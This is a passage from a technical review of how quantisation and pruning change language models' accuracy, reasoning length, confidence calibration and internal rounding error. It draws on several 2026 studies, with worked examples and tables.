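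They tested this by subtracting a fixed amount from the logits of 50 hesitation words at every step. For the smallest model under 3-bit AWQ, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 61.2%, still far below its original 85.6%. The average length fell from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens, and overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that hesitation words prolong the reasoning and cause some of the errors. The penalty also made the 16-bit models' answers shorter and, on average, slightly more accurate, so quantisation seems to strengthen a tendency these models already had. The reported gains are probably a little too high, because they use the best penalty strength for each setup.

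Another cause is that a compressed model has to continue its own imperfect text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) examines a version of Qwen3-0.6B compressed to an average of 2.79 bits per weight with quantisation-aware distillation. That training teaches the model to continue example solutions, but in use it has to continue its own. For the first few dozen tokens, it finished answers at about the same rate as the original, but after that it finished them less often. On MATH-500, 95% of its answers reached the length limit, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. On GSM8K, which needs shorter solutions, 32% reached the limit and 30% ended in repetition. The paper's remedy is to train the compressed model on text it has generated.

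In models with recurrent layers, errors can also build up in the running summary that these layers update at every token. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that storing this summary in plain 4-bit form made a Kimi model write an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the 65,536-token limit, and get almost no answers right. Its own method, which also uses about 4 bits, kept answers close to their original length and preserved accuracy.

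## Does a compressed model's confidence still match its accuracy?

Many systems use both a model's answer and the probability the model gives it. For example, a program that sorts insurance claims might process a claim automatically when the model is at least 90% confident and send it to a person otherwise. If compression changes the probabilities, the program may send the wrong claims to a person, even if the model's answers are as accurate as before.

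### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of its answers right when it is 80% confident. This sense of the word is unrelated to the calibration data that GPTQ and AWQ need. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

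ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Lower is better.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 of them (60%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Now suppose compression raises the two confidence levels to 95% and 80% without changing any answers. Accuracy is still 72%, but the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

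Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC is 0.62 both before and after compression, because compression did not change how the answers rank by confidence. A model that was 72% confident in all 100 answers would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

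Accuracy can also fall without raising the ECE, if confidence falls with it. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports one case. The 4-bit copy of Gemma-3-1B lost 5.7 points of accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but its ECE fell by 0.020.

### Lower confidence in the right answer

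In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used 4-bit GPTQ to quantise 13 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, then tested them on six multiple-choice question sets. On HellaSwag, the average probability assigned to the right answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7% in LLaMA-7B, from 61.1% to 59.7% in Mistral-7B, from 46.2% to 45.2% in the largest BLOOM model and from 50.4% to 49.8% in an OPT model of similar size. All four drops were statistically significant.

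These drops mostly reflect that the models chose the right answer less often, rather than that they became less sure of their answers. Their average confidence in the option they chose was between 96 and 97% before quantisation and changed by at most about 0.3 points. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the average probability it gives the right answer is almost the same as its accuracy. LLaMA-7B, for instance, gave the right answer an average probability of 56.8% and chose it 56.9% of the time.

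The original models were also badly calibrated, with about 96% confidence on questions they often got wrong. The scoring method probably causes much of this overconfidence, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an option. Over 30 tokens, an average difference of 0.1 in log-probability per token adds up to 3, which gives the higher-scoring of two options a probability of 95%. Other studies average over the tokens, which produces much lower confidence from the same model. Comparing an original with its compressed copy under one scoring method is therefore safer than comparing ECE values between studies.

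Proskurina and colleagues report that quantisation generally increased calibration error. The clearest case was LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, where the error rose by 4.1 points from 37.8. But the error sometimes fell, for example by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ.

In the BLOOM and OPT models, confidence changed most on questions where the original model's confidence was low. Similarly, answers flip mainly where margins are small. Confidence follows this pattern partly because the same change in logits moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. With two options, changing the gap between their logits by 0.5 can raise a probability from 50% to 62%, but lowers one of 95% only to 92%.

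### Mixed results in later studies

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used bitsandbytes to quantise five models with up to 7 billion weights to 8 and 4 bits. They measured adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin. The two Qwen models' calibration stayed the same or worsened at lower precision, while Mistral-7B's tended to improve. Llama-2-7B gave mixed results at 4 bits but was consistently better calibrated at 8. Phi-2 was steady or slightly better at 4 bits but erratic at 8, even though rounding error is larger at 4 bits.

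The 4-bit copies were usually a little less confident than the originals. The largest drop in confidence was 13%, for Llama-2-7B on a test of recognising toxic comments, where its accuracy also fell, by 14%. Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantisation does not substantially change confidence or calibration.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, covering eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and nine question sets. Under four ordinary 4-bit setups, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse than the original model's in 58 to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set, and accuracy was worse in 76 to 85%. If quantisation had no effect, about half the combinations would get worse by chance, so the evidence of harm is weaker for calibration than for accuracy.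 The average reported changes in ECE were also small, ranging from an improvement of 0.009 to a worsening of 0.015.

Confidence also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the six sets in which every question has an answer, the original models' confidence averaged 84.2% when they were right and 70.7% when they were wrong, a gap of 13.5 points. With NF4, the gap was 12.5 points.

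In *Bits or permutations?* (November 2026), Khan, L and Misri report a much larger change in two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. They quantised the models by simple round-to-nearest and scored each on 1,200 four-option questions, asking every question with the options in eight different orders.

| Model | Precision | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
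| 0.6 billion | 16-bit | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| | 6-bit | 67.9% | 51.2% | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| | 4-bit | 68.3% | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 1.7 billion | 16-bit | 91.4% | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| | 6-bit | 92.6% | 68.3% | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| | 4-bit | 90.2% | 61.8% | 0.284 | 0.750 |

At 4 bits, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.182 to 0.332. Its confidence hardly changed, but its accuracy fell by 14.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the rise. A benchmark score would have shown the drop in accuracy, but not that AUROC fell to 0.560, meaning the model's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A better quantisation method would probably have done less harm.

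The 4-bit copy also picked the first option 78% of the time, although the researchers rotated the options so that each appeared equally often in every position. Much of its apparent loss of knowledge was therefore a preference for the first option.

### Shifts towards one answer

Abbas and colleagues argue that such preferences explain the largest reported calibration losses. They tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on five question sets, using 16-bit, 8-bit (LLM.int8()) and 4-bit (NF4) versions of each model. The largest increase in ECE was 0.154, for the 4-bit version of SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ.

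This model could not do the task even before quantisation. The AUROC of its probability for "yes", which measures how well it separates questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, was 0.517 at 16 bits and 0.553 at 4 bits. But quantisation lowered the share of questions it answered "yes" from 58% to 19%, while the correct answer was "yes" for 62% of them.

To see how this raises the ECE, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every question. It always answers yes, and if yes is correct for 62% of the questions, its ECE is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. If compression lowers the probability to 45%, the model always answers no, with 55% confidence. It is now right only 38% of the time, so its ECE rises to 0.55 − 0.38 = 0.17, although its answers didn't depend on the question before compression either.

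Abbas and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a constant to the model's score for "yes", which corrects a general lean towards one answer without changing the ranking of the questions. They chose the constant using half of the questions and applied it to the other half. With this correction, the ECE fell by 0.031 instead of rising by 0.154.

The second-largest loss, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, had the same cause. The model's share of "yes" answers fell from 48% to 38%, and the correction turned the loss into an improvement of 0.008. This model could do the task reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so the explanation also applies to a model that does better than chance.

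Across all 80 comparisons with the original models, 11 changes in ECE had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and about four would be expected to by chance. Calibration improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five. Abbas and colleagues could rule out changes larger than 0.02 in 48 of the 80 comparisons and larger than 0.03 in 68. In the other 12, a change larger than 0.03 remains possible.

This is the strongest objection to the claim that quantisation harms confidence, at least for small models and the two bitsandbytes methods in the study. It changes how we should explain the damage, since correcting by a single constant can undo much of it. The shifts still matter, because a user of the 4-bit SmolLM2 would get worse answers and worse probabilities. The correction also leaves some changes unexplained. The largest improvement, 0.071 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on BoolQ, was still 0.055 afterwards,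 and the correction does not apply to questions with more than two options.

### Does the objection reach larger models?

Abbas and colleagues found that calibration changes are mostly small and inconsistent. They tested no model above 2 billion weights and make no claim about larger ones, but results for larger models agree with theirs. Singh and Sajjad found no substantial change in models with up to 7 billion weights, and the average changes that Yang and colleagues report are well below the 0.037 change that answer preference caused in Llama-3.2-1B.

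Larger models can also shift towards one answer. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the model reads a passage and decides whether a question is answerable from it. When they quantised the eight models with GPTQ, using Wikipedia text as calibration data, the share of questions labelled answerable moved by 23 points on average. Llama-3.2-1B was an extreme case under another setup, but it can't explain the whole average here, because even if its share had moved by 100 points, the other seven would average about 12. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of "answerable" moved far from the unquantised model's, mainly on questions that do have an answer.

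Nobody has yet applied the yes-or-no correction to these larger models, so we don't know how much of their change in ECE comes from answer preference. The studies also don't cover the largest models in use, which have hundreds of billions of weights.

### Does confidence stay reliable in the same subjects?

A model's confidence may be more informative in some subjects than in others. If quantisation preserves the ranking of subjects, a developer can test the original model once and use the results for its quantised copies. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested this by putting 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a GGUF format that stores most weights in 5 bits. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

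The study used two measures, AUROC and the M-ratio. The M-ratio comes from psychology and divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (meta-d′) by a measure of how well the model does the task (d′). A value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's task performance predicts.

| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, Q5_K_M |
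|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.542 | 0.606 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 1.210 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.436 | 1.352 |

The subjects stayed in the same order when ranked by AUROC, but arts fell from first to last when ranked by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio orders. The ranks in the table give −0.20, but the discrepancy matters little with only four subjects.

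The M-ratio is unstable because it divides meta-d′ by d′. In arts, d′ rose from 0.559 to 0.891 after quantisation while meta-d′ fell from 0.862 to 0.540, and the division magnified both changes. When d′ is this small, minor errors in it can change the ratio a lot. Cacioli therefore recommends AUROC for comparing formats.

The stable AUROC order is encouraging but weak evidence. Four subjects would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and history and geography differ by only 0.004 at 16 bits. The gap between the best and worst subjects also grew from 0.037 to 0.091. The result covers one model and one fairly mild form of quantisation.

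### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, for example by writing "Confidence: 85". Few studies have examined how compression affects these statements, and the clearest evidence comes from models that read images as well as text. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked Qwen2-VL models to pick the name of the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. Each photograph appeared in its clean form and in 18 damaged versions, which varied in the kind and degree of damage, such as blur or glare, for a total of 1,900 answers per model.

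Quantising the 2-billion-weight model to NF4 lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%. But the share of replies with a usable confidence number fell from 99% to 64%, because the 4-bit copy often wrote just the name of the dish. The AUROC of its token probabilities also fell, from 0.95 to 0.80. The change in format may have contributed, because when a reply starts with the dish instead of the word "Answer", the probability of the first token also depends on how likely the model was to use the requested format.

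Even at full precision, the confidence scores the model did state were a poor guide to which answers were correct. They had an excellent ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of only 0.56, because the model stated nearly the same high confidence every time and was right about 90% of the time. Its token probabilities had a worse ECE, at 0.053, but were far better for identifying errors.

Ferdous also tested models that answered only when their confidence, measured from token probabilities, was above a fixed threshold. The threshold was set so that each model answered 90% of the clean photographs. On photographs with severe glare, the small 4-bit model answered 65% and got 12% of all the photographs wrong. A 4-bit model with 7 billion weights answered 44% and made no errors. Ferdous didn't test the larger model at full precision, so the results don't show how much quantisation changed it.

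### Correcting confidence after compression

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a constant called the temperature. Developers choose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match its accuracy on questions with known answers. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 95%, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 81%.

Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each combination of model and question set. On the six sets in which every question has an answer, the average ECE of the NF4 copies was 0.015 above that of the original models before this correction and 0.050 below it afterwards. But the original models were not corrected, and the same correction would probably have lowered their ECE too.

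Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, so it can't correct a flipped answer, but adding a separate constant for each option can. In the same study, this raised the quantised models' average accuracy on the six sets from 68.3% to 69.9%. A more flexible correction reached 70.3%, but the share of answers that agreed with the original model fell from 82.5% to 77.7%. A developer who wants a faithful copy of a model that has already passed its tests may prefer not to use it.

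Systems that decline to answer when unsure also need a new threshold after compression. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models answered school science questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. With a threshold set separately at each precision, the risk of error stayed below the 10% limit in every case. Quantisation affected the share of questions the models answered more than it affected this risk. A new threshold can therefore limit errors, but it may leave more questions for a person to answer.

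### Confidence in pruned models

Direct tests of how pruning affects confidence in language models are also scarce. Fu and colleagues' work on truthfulness used a classifier on internal activations, which may change differently from answer probabilities. The most relevant study is *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), by Shihab, Habib and Mondal, which tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with half its weights removed.

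Shihab and colleagues had the model sort texts into categories and used conformal prediction, a method that returns a list of possible labels instead of one. The method first runs the model on a sample with known labels and finds a cut-off that 90% of the correct labels pass. For each new text, it returns every label above the cut-off. If the new texts resemble the sample, the list contains the correct label about 90% of the time whichever model produced the probabilities, but a model that can't separate likely labels from unlikely ones needs longer lists to reach that rate.

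On a task with 14 categories, lists of possible labels that included the correct one 90% of the time averaged 11.2 labels after pruning with Wanda and 10.1 with SparseGPT. Randomly chosen labels would need lists averaging 12.6 to reach the same 90%, so the pruned models' lists were formally reliable but gave the user very little information. On a task with 77 kinds of bank request, the lists averaged 39.8 labels with Wanda and 36.7 with SparseGPT. Temperature scaling can't shorten such lists much, because it can't restore distinctions that the model no longer makes.

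Their alternative changes the pruning itself, giving a weight a higher score if removing it would strongly change the probability of the correct label on a set of labelled examples. With SparseGPT, this shortened the lists on the 14-category task from 10.1 to 8.6 labels and raised accuracy from 34.7% to 36.6%. With Wanda, it shortened the lists from 11.2 to 9.0 labels, but accuracy fell from 31.0% to 29.5%. A simpler method that also used labelled examples reached 9.2 labels, so most of the reduction in list length comes from having labelled examples.

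### Averaging over option orders

Another repair for multiple-choice questions is to ask each question several times with the options in different positions and average the probabilities. If a model prefers the first position, each option gets that advantage once, so the effect cancels out. With four orders, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 47.8% in the 4-bit copy of the 0.6-billion-weight model that Khan and colleagues tested, and ECE fell from 0.332 to 0.087. In the 4-bit copy of the 1.7-billion-weight model, ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.086.

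Averaging improved the full-precision models too. The smaller one's ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.032, so its 4-bit copy remained less well calibrated. The copy's AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.658, still below the full-precision model's 0.721 with the same averaging. The method takes four times as much computation and works only on multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing calibration data to preserve uncertainty

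Yang and colleagues designed Doubt-Preserving Quantization to keep quantisation from changing a model's confidence. Developers often give GPTQ ordinary web or Wikipedia text as calibration data. The new method mixes ordinary text with random questions and with questions on which the original model's top two options were almost equally probable. The quantiser stays the same, and the finished copy needs no extra computation.

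In the test of whether a passage answers a question, calibrating on a sample with 75% doubtful questions gave 85.0% agreement with the original model, compared with 74.5% for Wikipedia text. The share of questions labelled answerable moved by 10 points with the 75% sample and 23 with Wikipedia text. A sample of only doubtful questions gave 80.8% agreement. On the six ordinary multiple-choice sets, the 75% mixture did worse than several simpler samples. It gave 81.8% agreement, compared with 86.4% for NF4, which needs no calibration data.

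The method is meant to preserve the original model's uncertainty, which may itself be badly calibrated. Over all nine sets, the GPTQ copies made with the 75% mixture had a worse ECE than the original in 62.5% of cases, slightly more than the 58.3% for copies made with Wikipedia text. With AWQ, the mixture gave slightly higher agreement on the answerability test than Wikipedia text (85.5% versus 84.8%) but a worse ECE (0.250 versus 0.212).

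## Why does the same compression spare one model and damage another?

The number of bits poorly predicts how much quantisation damages a model. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 76 quantised copies of ten models from five families. They used four methods to store the weights in 2 to 8 bits, left the activations at full precision, and tested the copies on 11 benchmarks. For each copy, they calculated retention, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that the copy kept.

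At 4 bits, the copies of models with 7 to 14 billion weights kept 87 to 99%. Retention varied most at 3 bits, where it depended heavily on both the model and the method. The table gives 3-bit retention in per cent.

| Model | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ | SpQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0 | 72.6 | 81.6 | 89.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.7 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 88.5 |
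| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.0 | 87.1 | 90.8 | 94.5 |

SpQR did best on every model, but it uses some extra memory because it stores the weights most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. GPTQ did better than AWQ on Llama-2-7B but worse on Llama-3-8B, so a ranking of methods on one model may not hold for another.

Size and task matter as well. The next table shows retention for Qwen3 models under GPTQ.

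| Weights | 4-bit, all tasks | 3-bit, all tasks | 3-bit, common sense | 3-bit, knowledge | 3-bit, reasoning | 2-bit, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8 | 30.6 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7 | 44.2 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 95.4 | 72.4 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 95.9 | 81.2 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 98.1 | 87.9 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

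Larger models withstand 3-bit rounding much better, but they all fail at 2 bits. The gap between the common-sense tests and the knowledge and reasoning tests is partly due to their format. The common-sense tests are all multiple choice, but the model has to write its answers for TriviaQA in the knowledge group and GSM8K in the reasoning group.

### How rounding error enters a layer

To explain these differences, Zhou and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio inside the models. The signal is what the full-precision model computes, and the noise is the difference that quantisation makes. The ratio compares their energies (sums of squares) in decibels, so 10 decibels means that the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and 20 decibels a hundred times. For a single row of weights w with rounding error e, the ratio splits into three parts:

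signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the activations in a given task excite the weights, and N measures how strongly the same activations excite the rounding errors.

Suppose a row has two weights of 0.5. The first multiplies activations with a typical size of 10, the second multiplies activations with a typical size of 1, and the two sets of activations vary independently. The signal energy is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 25.25. If rounding changes only the first weight, by 0.05, the noise energy is 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20 decibels. If it changes only the second weight, by the same amount, the noise energy is 0.0025 and the ratio is about 40 decibels. M and S are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from N.

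Using fewer bits mainly lowers M, while the choice of method affects both M and N. Round-to-nearest did badly on both, and SpQR did well on both. AWQ kept the weight errors small, but those errors lined up more with the activations. GPTQ's main weakness was a low M, as expected of a method that adjusts the remaining weights to cancel errors in the layer's output.

M doesn't depend on the task, because the weights and their errors are the same for every input. But GSM8K maths problems produced activations that amplified these errors more than Wikipedia text or HellaSwag did, so the same 3-bit model had a lower signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K.

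### How the error grows from layer to layer

Each layer receives the errors of all the layers before it and adds its own. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a recurrence:

R(next) ≈ G × R + Q

R is the ratio of noise energy to signal energy at a layer's input, Q is the new noise from rounding that layer's weights, and G is the gain, the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the noise it receives. Suppose each of 30 layers adds noise equal to 0.1% of the signal energy. After the last layer, the total noise is 3% of the signal energy if the gain is 1, 16% if it is 1.1, and about 1% if it is 0.9.

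In Qwen3 models with 3-bit GPTQ weights, noise inherited from earlier layers outweighed the noise each layer added, in the early, middle and late layers. The smaller models kept amplifying the inherited noise through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. Larger models also tended to add less new noise at each layer.

The evidence that this noise causes the lost accuracy is indirect. When two copies of a model differed only in number of bits, the one with the higher signal-to-noise ratio kept more accuracy in 98% of pairs. When they differed only in compression method, this held in 87 to 89% of pairs. For models of different sizes, it held in 88 to 89% of pairs when the researchers calculated the ratio from a typical dimension of the vectors. It held in only 48%, about chance, when they pooled the energy of all layers and dimensions,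 possibly because a few very large dimensions can dominate the pooled figure.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found a related difference between two 3-billion-weight models quantised to 3 bits with GPTQ. In Llama-3.2-3B, the damage was concentrated in early layers, spread through the later ones and was hard to correct locally. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was concentrated in late layers, so it had fewer layers to spread through. A test that limited the correction to particular layers supported this explanation. It is unknown whether this also explains the contrast between the large Llama and Qwen models on long inputs.

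### When one large activation erases the small ones

When the software rounds activations too, outliers become a major source of differences between models. As with weights, the largest value sets the step of the grid. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measure how extreme that value is with the crest factor, the peak divided by the root-mean-square:

crest factor = max|h| / √(average of h²)

The crest factor determines the size of the rounding error. On a 4-bit grid without clipping, the step s is the largest value divided by 7. If values fall evenly between grid points, the average squared error is s²/12. Dividing by the average squared value gives

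noise energy / signal energy ≈ (crest factor)² / 588

A crest factor of 3.85 gives 2.5%, and one of 6.98 gives 8.3%. The measured values for two versions of the same activations were 2.5% and 8.0%.

At a crest factor of 30, the formula gives more than 100% and no longer applies, because most values are smaller than half a step and round to zero. In the five models tested, the most extreme activations were those entering the last matrix of each MLP layer, with average crest factors between 27 and 47. With 4-bit rounding, 93 to 98% of these values became zero, and the values that became zero had accounted for 19 to 31% of the energy.

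Rounding small values to zero can do more damage than adding random noise of the same size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the vector passing between two layers to 3 bits in models from four families, then replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size. The models typically kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a token from earlier in the prompt with the rounding error, compared with 68% with the noise. On retrieval, where the model has to recall the value paired with a key, they kept none of their accuracy with the rounding error and 22% with the noise. When the researchers kept the size of every error but chose its sign at random, the damage was about the same as with noise. Rounding to zero always removes part of the signal, while a random error is as likely to increase a value as to reduce it.

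The difference is less clear when every layer has rounded inputs. At 6 bits, random noise harmed copying about half as much as the real rounding error did. It harmed retrieval 59% as much as the real error in Llama-3.2-3B, but equally in Qwen3-1.7B.

### Spreading outliers with a rotation

A Hadamard rotation mixes the numbers in a vector so that each new number contains a little of every old one. Each entry in its matrix is 1 or −1, divided by a constant that keeps the vector's length the same. Applying the reverse rotation to the weights cancels the first, so the layer's output is unchanged before rounding.

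Rounding the vector (16, 1, −1, 0) to a 4-bit grid turns both the 1 and the −1 into zero, because the step is 16/7, or about 2.3. A Hadamard rotation turns the vector into (8, 7, 9, 8), for which the step is only about 1.3. Rounding this and rotating it back gives about (15.4, 1.3, −1.3, 0). The large value is slightly off, but the small ones are no longer rounded to zero.

After a full rotation, every set of activations that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured had a crest factor between 3.5 and 3.9, about the same as random numbers from a bell curve. The values that became zero now carried only about 0.5% of the energy. The remaining error behaved much more like noise, and perplexity ranked their quantised models well when the error was noise-like.

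Qwen3-4B was an exception because of the width of its vectors. QuaRot, a widely used rotation method, can build Hadamard matrices only for certain widths. The vectors entering the model's last MLP matrix are 9,728 numbers wide, which isn't one of those widths. The usual workaround is to split each vector into 19 blocks of 512 and rotate each block separately, but an outlier then stays within its own block. The crest factor remained at about 7, and rounding these activations alone raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3.

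A full-width Hadamard matrix can be built by combining one of size 76 with one of size 128. Using this matrix for the rotation reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy loss on TriviaQA from 0.112 to 0.060, averaged over three random versions of the rotation. For 256 tokens or more, it ran about as fast as the block rotation.

Of 42 popular open models, ten have at least one width that QuaRot can't rotate in one piece, but few seem to be damaged as much. With block rotation, Qwen2.5-7B had a crest factor of 4.8, and rotating at full width instead reduced its TriviaQA loss from 0.038 to 0.018. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a crest factor of 4.1 and showed no clear gain from full-width rotation.

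The crest factor is better at flagging a risk of damage than at predicting whether damage will occur. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 6-bit models without rotation to rotated 4-bit models with the same perplexity. Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.1 points lower without rotation at finding answers in documents. Llama-3.2-3B did equally well either way, although rounding had deleted more of its signal.

### Which parts of this apply to weights?

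The step is calculated the same way for weights, but weights are quantised in small groups, so an outlier affects only the values in its own group. The activation experiments instead used one scale for each token's whole vector. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore don't claim that their results carry over to NVFP4, which also uses small groups.

Large activations also matter when only the weights are rounded, because they magnify any error in the weights they multiply. The term N in the signal-to-noise study measures this effect, and AWQ is designed to limit it.

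Rounding only the weights can also harm retrieval, but not in every model. With 4-bit AWQ weights, Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose from 19.9 to 21.0, while its score on the key-and-value test fell from 48.0% to 38.3%. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, three other models lost 2 to 5 points on a similar test, but Qwen3-1.7B gained 5 points. The researchers couldn't explain the gain, and they haven't shown that deleted values cause the losses when only the weights are rounded.

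### How sample text decides which skills survive pruning

Wanda and SparseGPT select weights to remove based partly on activations from the calibration data. Suppose a weight of 0.3 multiplies an input whose norm is 1 on web pages and 20 on computer code. Wanda scores the weight 0.3 if the calibration sample is web text and 6 if it is code. With the web sample, Wanda may well remove a weight that the model needs for programming.

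Earlier work found that the choice of calibration data has little effect on average accuracy. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, call this an "averaging artifact". They removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, calibrating each run on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained. "General" covers TriviaQA and predicting the last word of a passage.

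| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Average accuracy on the two common-sense tests differed by only 2.85 points across four choices of calibration data. On code, calibrating with the web sample preserved almost none of the original score, while calibrating with the equal mixture preserved about half.

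An average can hide such differences by leaving out a skill, as the common-sense average leaves out code, or by letting higher scores on some skills offset lower scores on others. When Xu and colleagues pruned with Wanda, four single calibration sources gave overall scores within 0.92 points of each other, although their scores differed by up to 7.2 points on general tasks, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on maths.

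Calibration data matters more as pruning gets heavier. Under SparseGPT, the equal mixture's overall lead over web text grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%. Calibration data also matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda, whose overall scores at 60% differed by only 4.4 points. A likely reason is that SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights.

The equal mixture has an advantage because it was drawn from the same four kinds of skill that the tests measure. It kept its lead on new benchmarks, but those covered the same skills. The results therefore suggest that a skill missing from the sample is at risk, including skills that none of these tests cover. The commonsense figures also look unreliable for at least one method. Magnitude pruning of Llama-3.1-8B kept only 20.4% of the score on two multiple-choice sets, where random guessing would keep at least 37.5%.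 This result comes from a separate baseline that uses no calibration data, so it doesn't affect the comparison above.

### Removing half the weights in different patterns

The pattern of the removed weights matters even when their number is the same. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of three models, either without a fixed structure or in the 2:4 pattern. They then repaired the models with local reconstruction, which trains the remaining weights one block at a time to reproduce the original block's output. Accuracy is the average over seven mostly multiple-choice tests.

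| Model and pattern | Accuracy, pruned | Accuracy, repaired | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, pruned | Perplexity, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unstructured | 56.9 | 58.7 | 5.83 | 8.96 | 7.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2:4 | 45.7 | 54.4 | 5.83 | 21.85 | 10.31 |
| Llama-2-13B, unstructured | 60.3 | 61.4 | 4.57 | 5.54 | 5.25 |
| Llama-2-13B, 2:4 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 4.57 | 8.39 | 6.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, unstructured | 68.0 | 69.2 | 4.90 | 6.09 | 5.92 |
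| Qwen-2.5-32B, 2:4 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 4.90 | 8.00 | 5.97 |

Llama-3-8B lost 11 points more with the 2:4 pattern than with unstructured pruning, and repair closed most of that gap. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the gap was only 1.6 points before repair and nearly disappeared afterwards.

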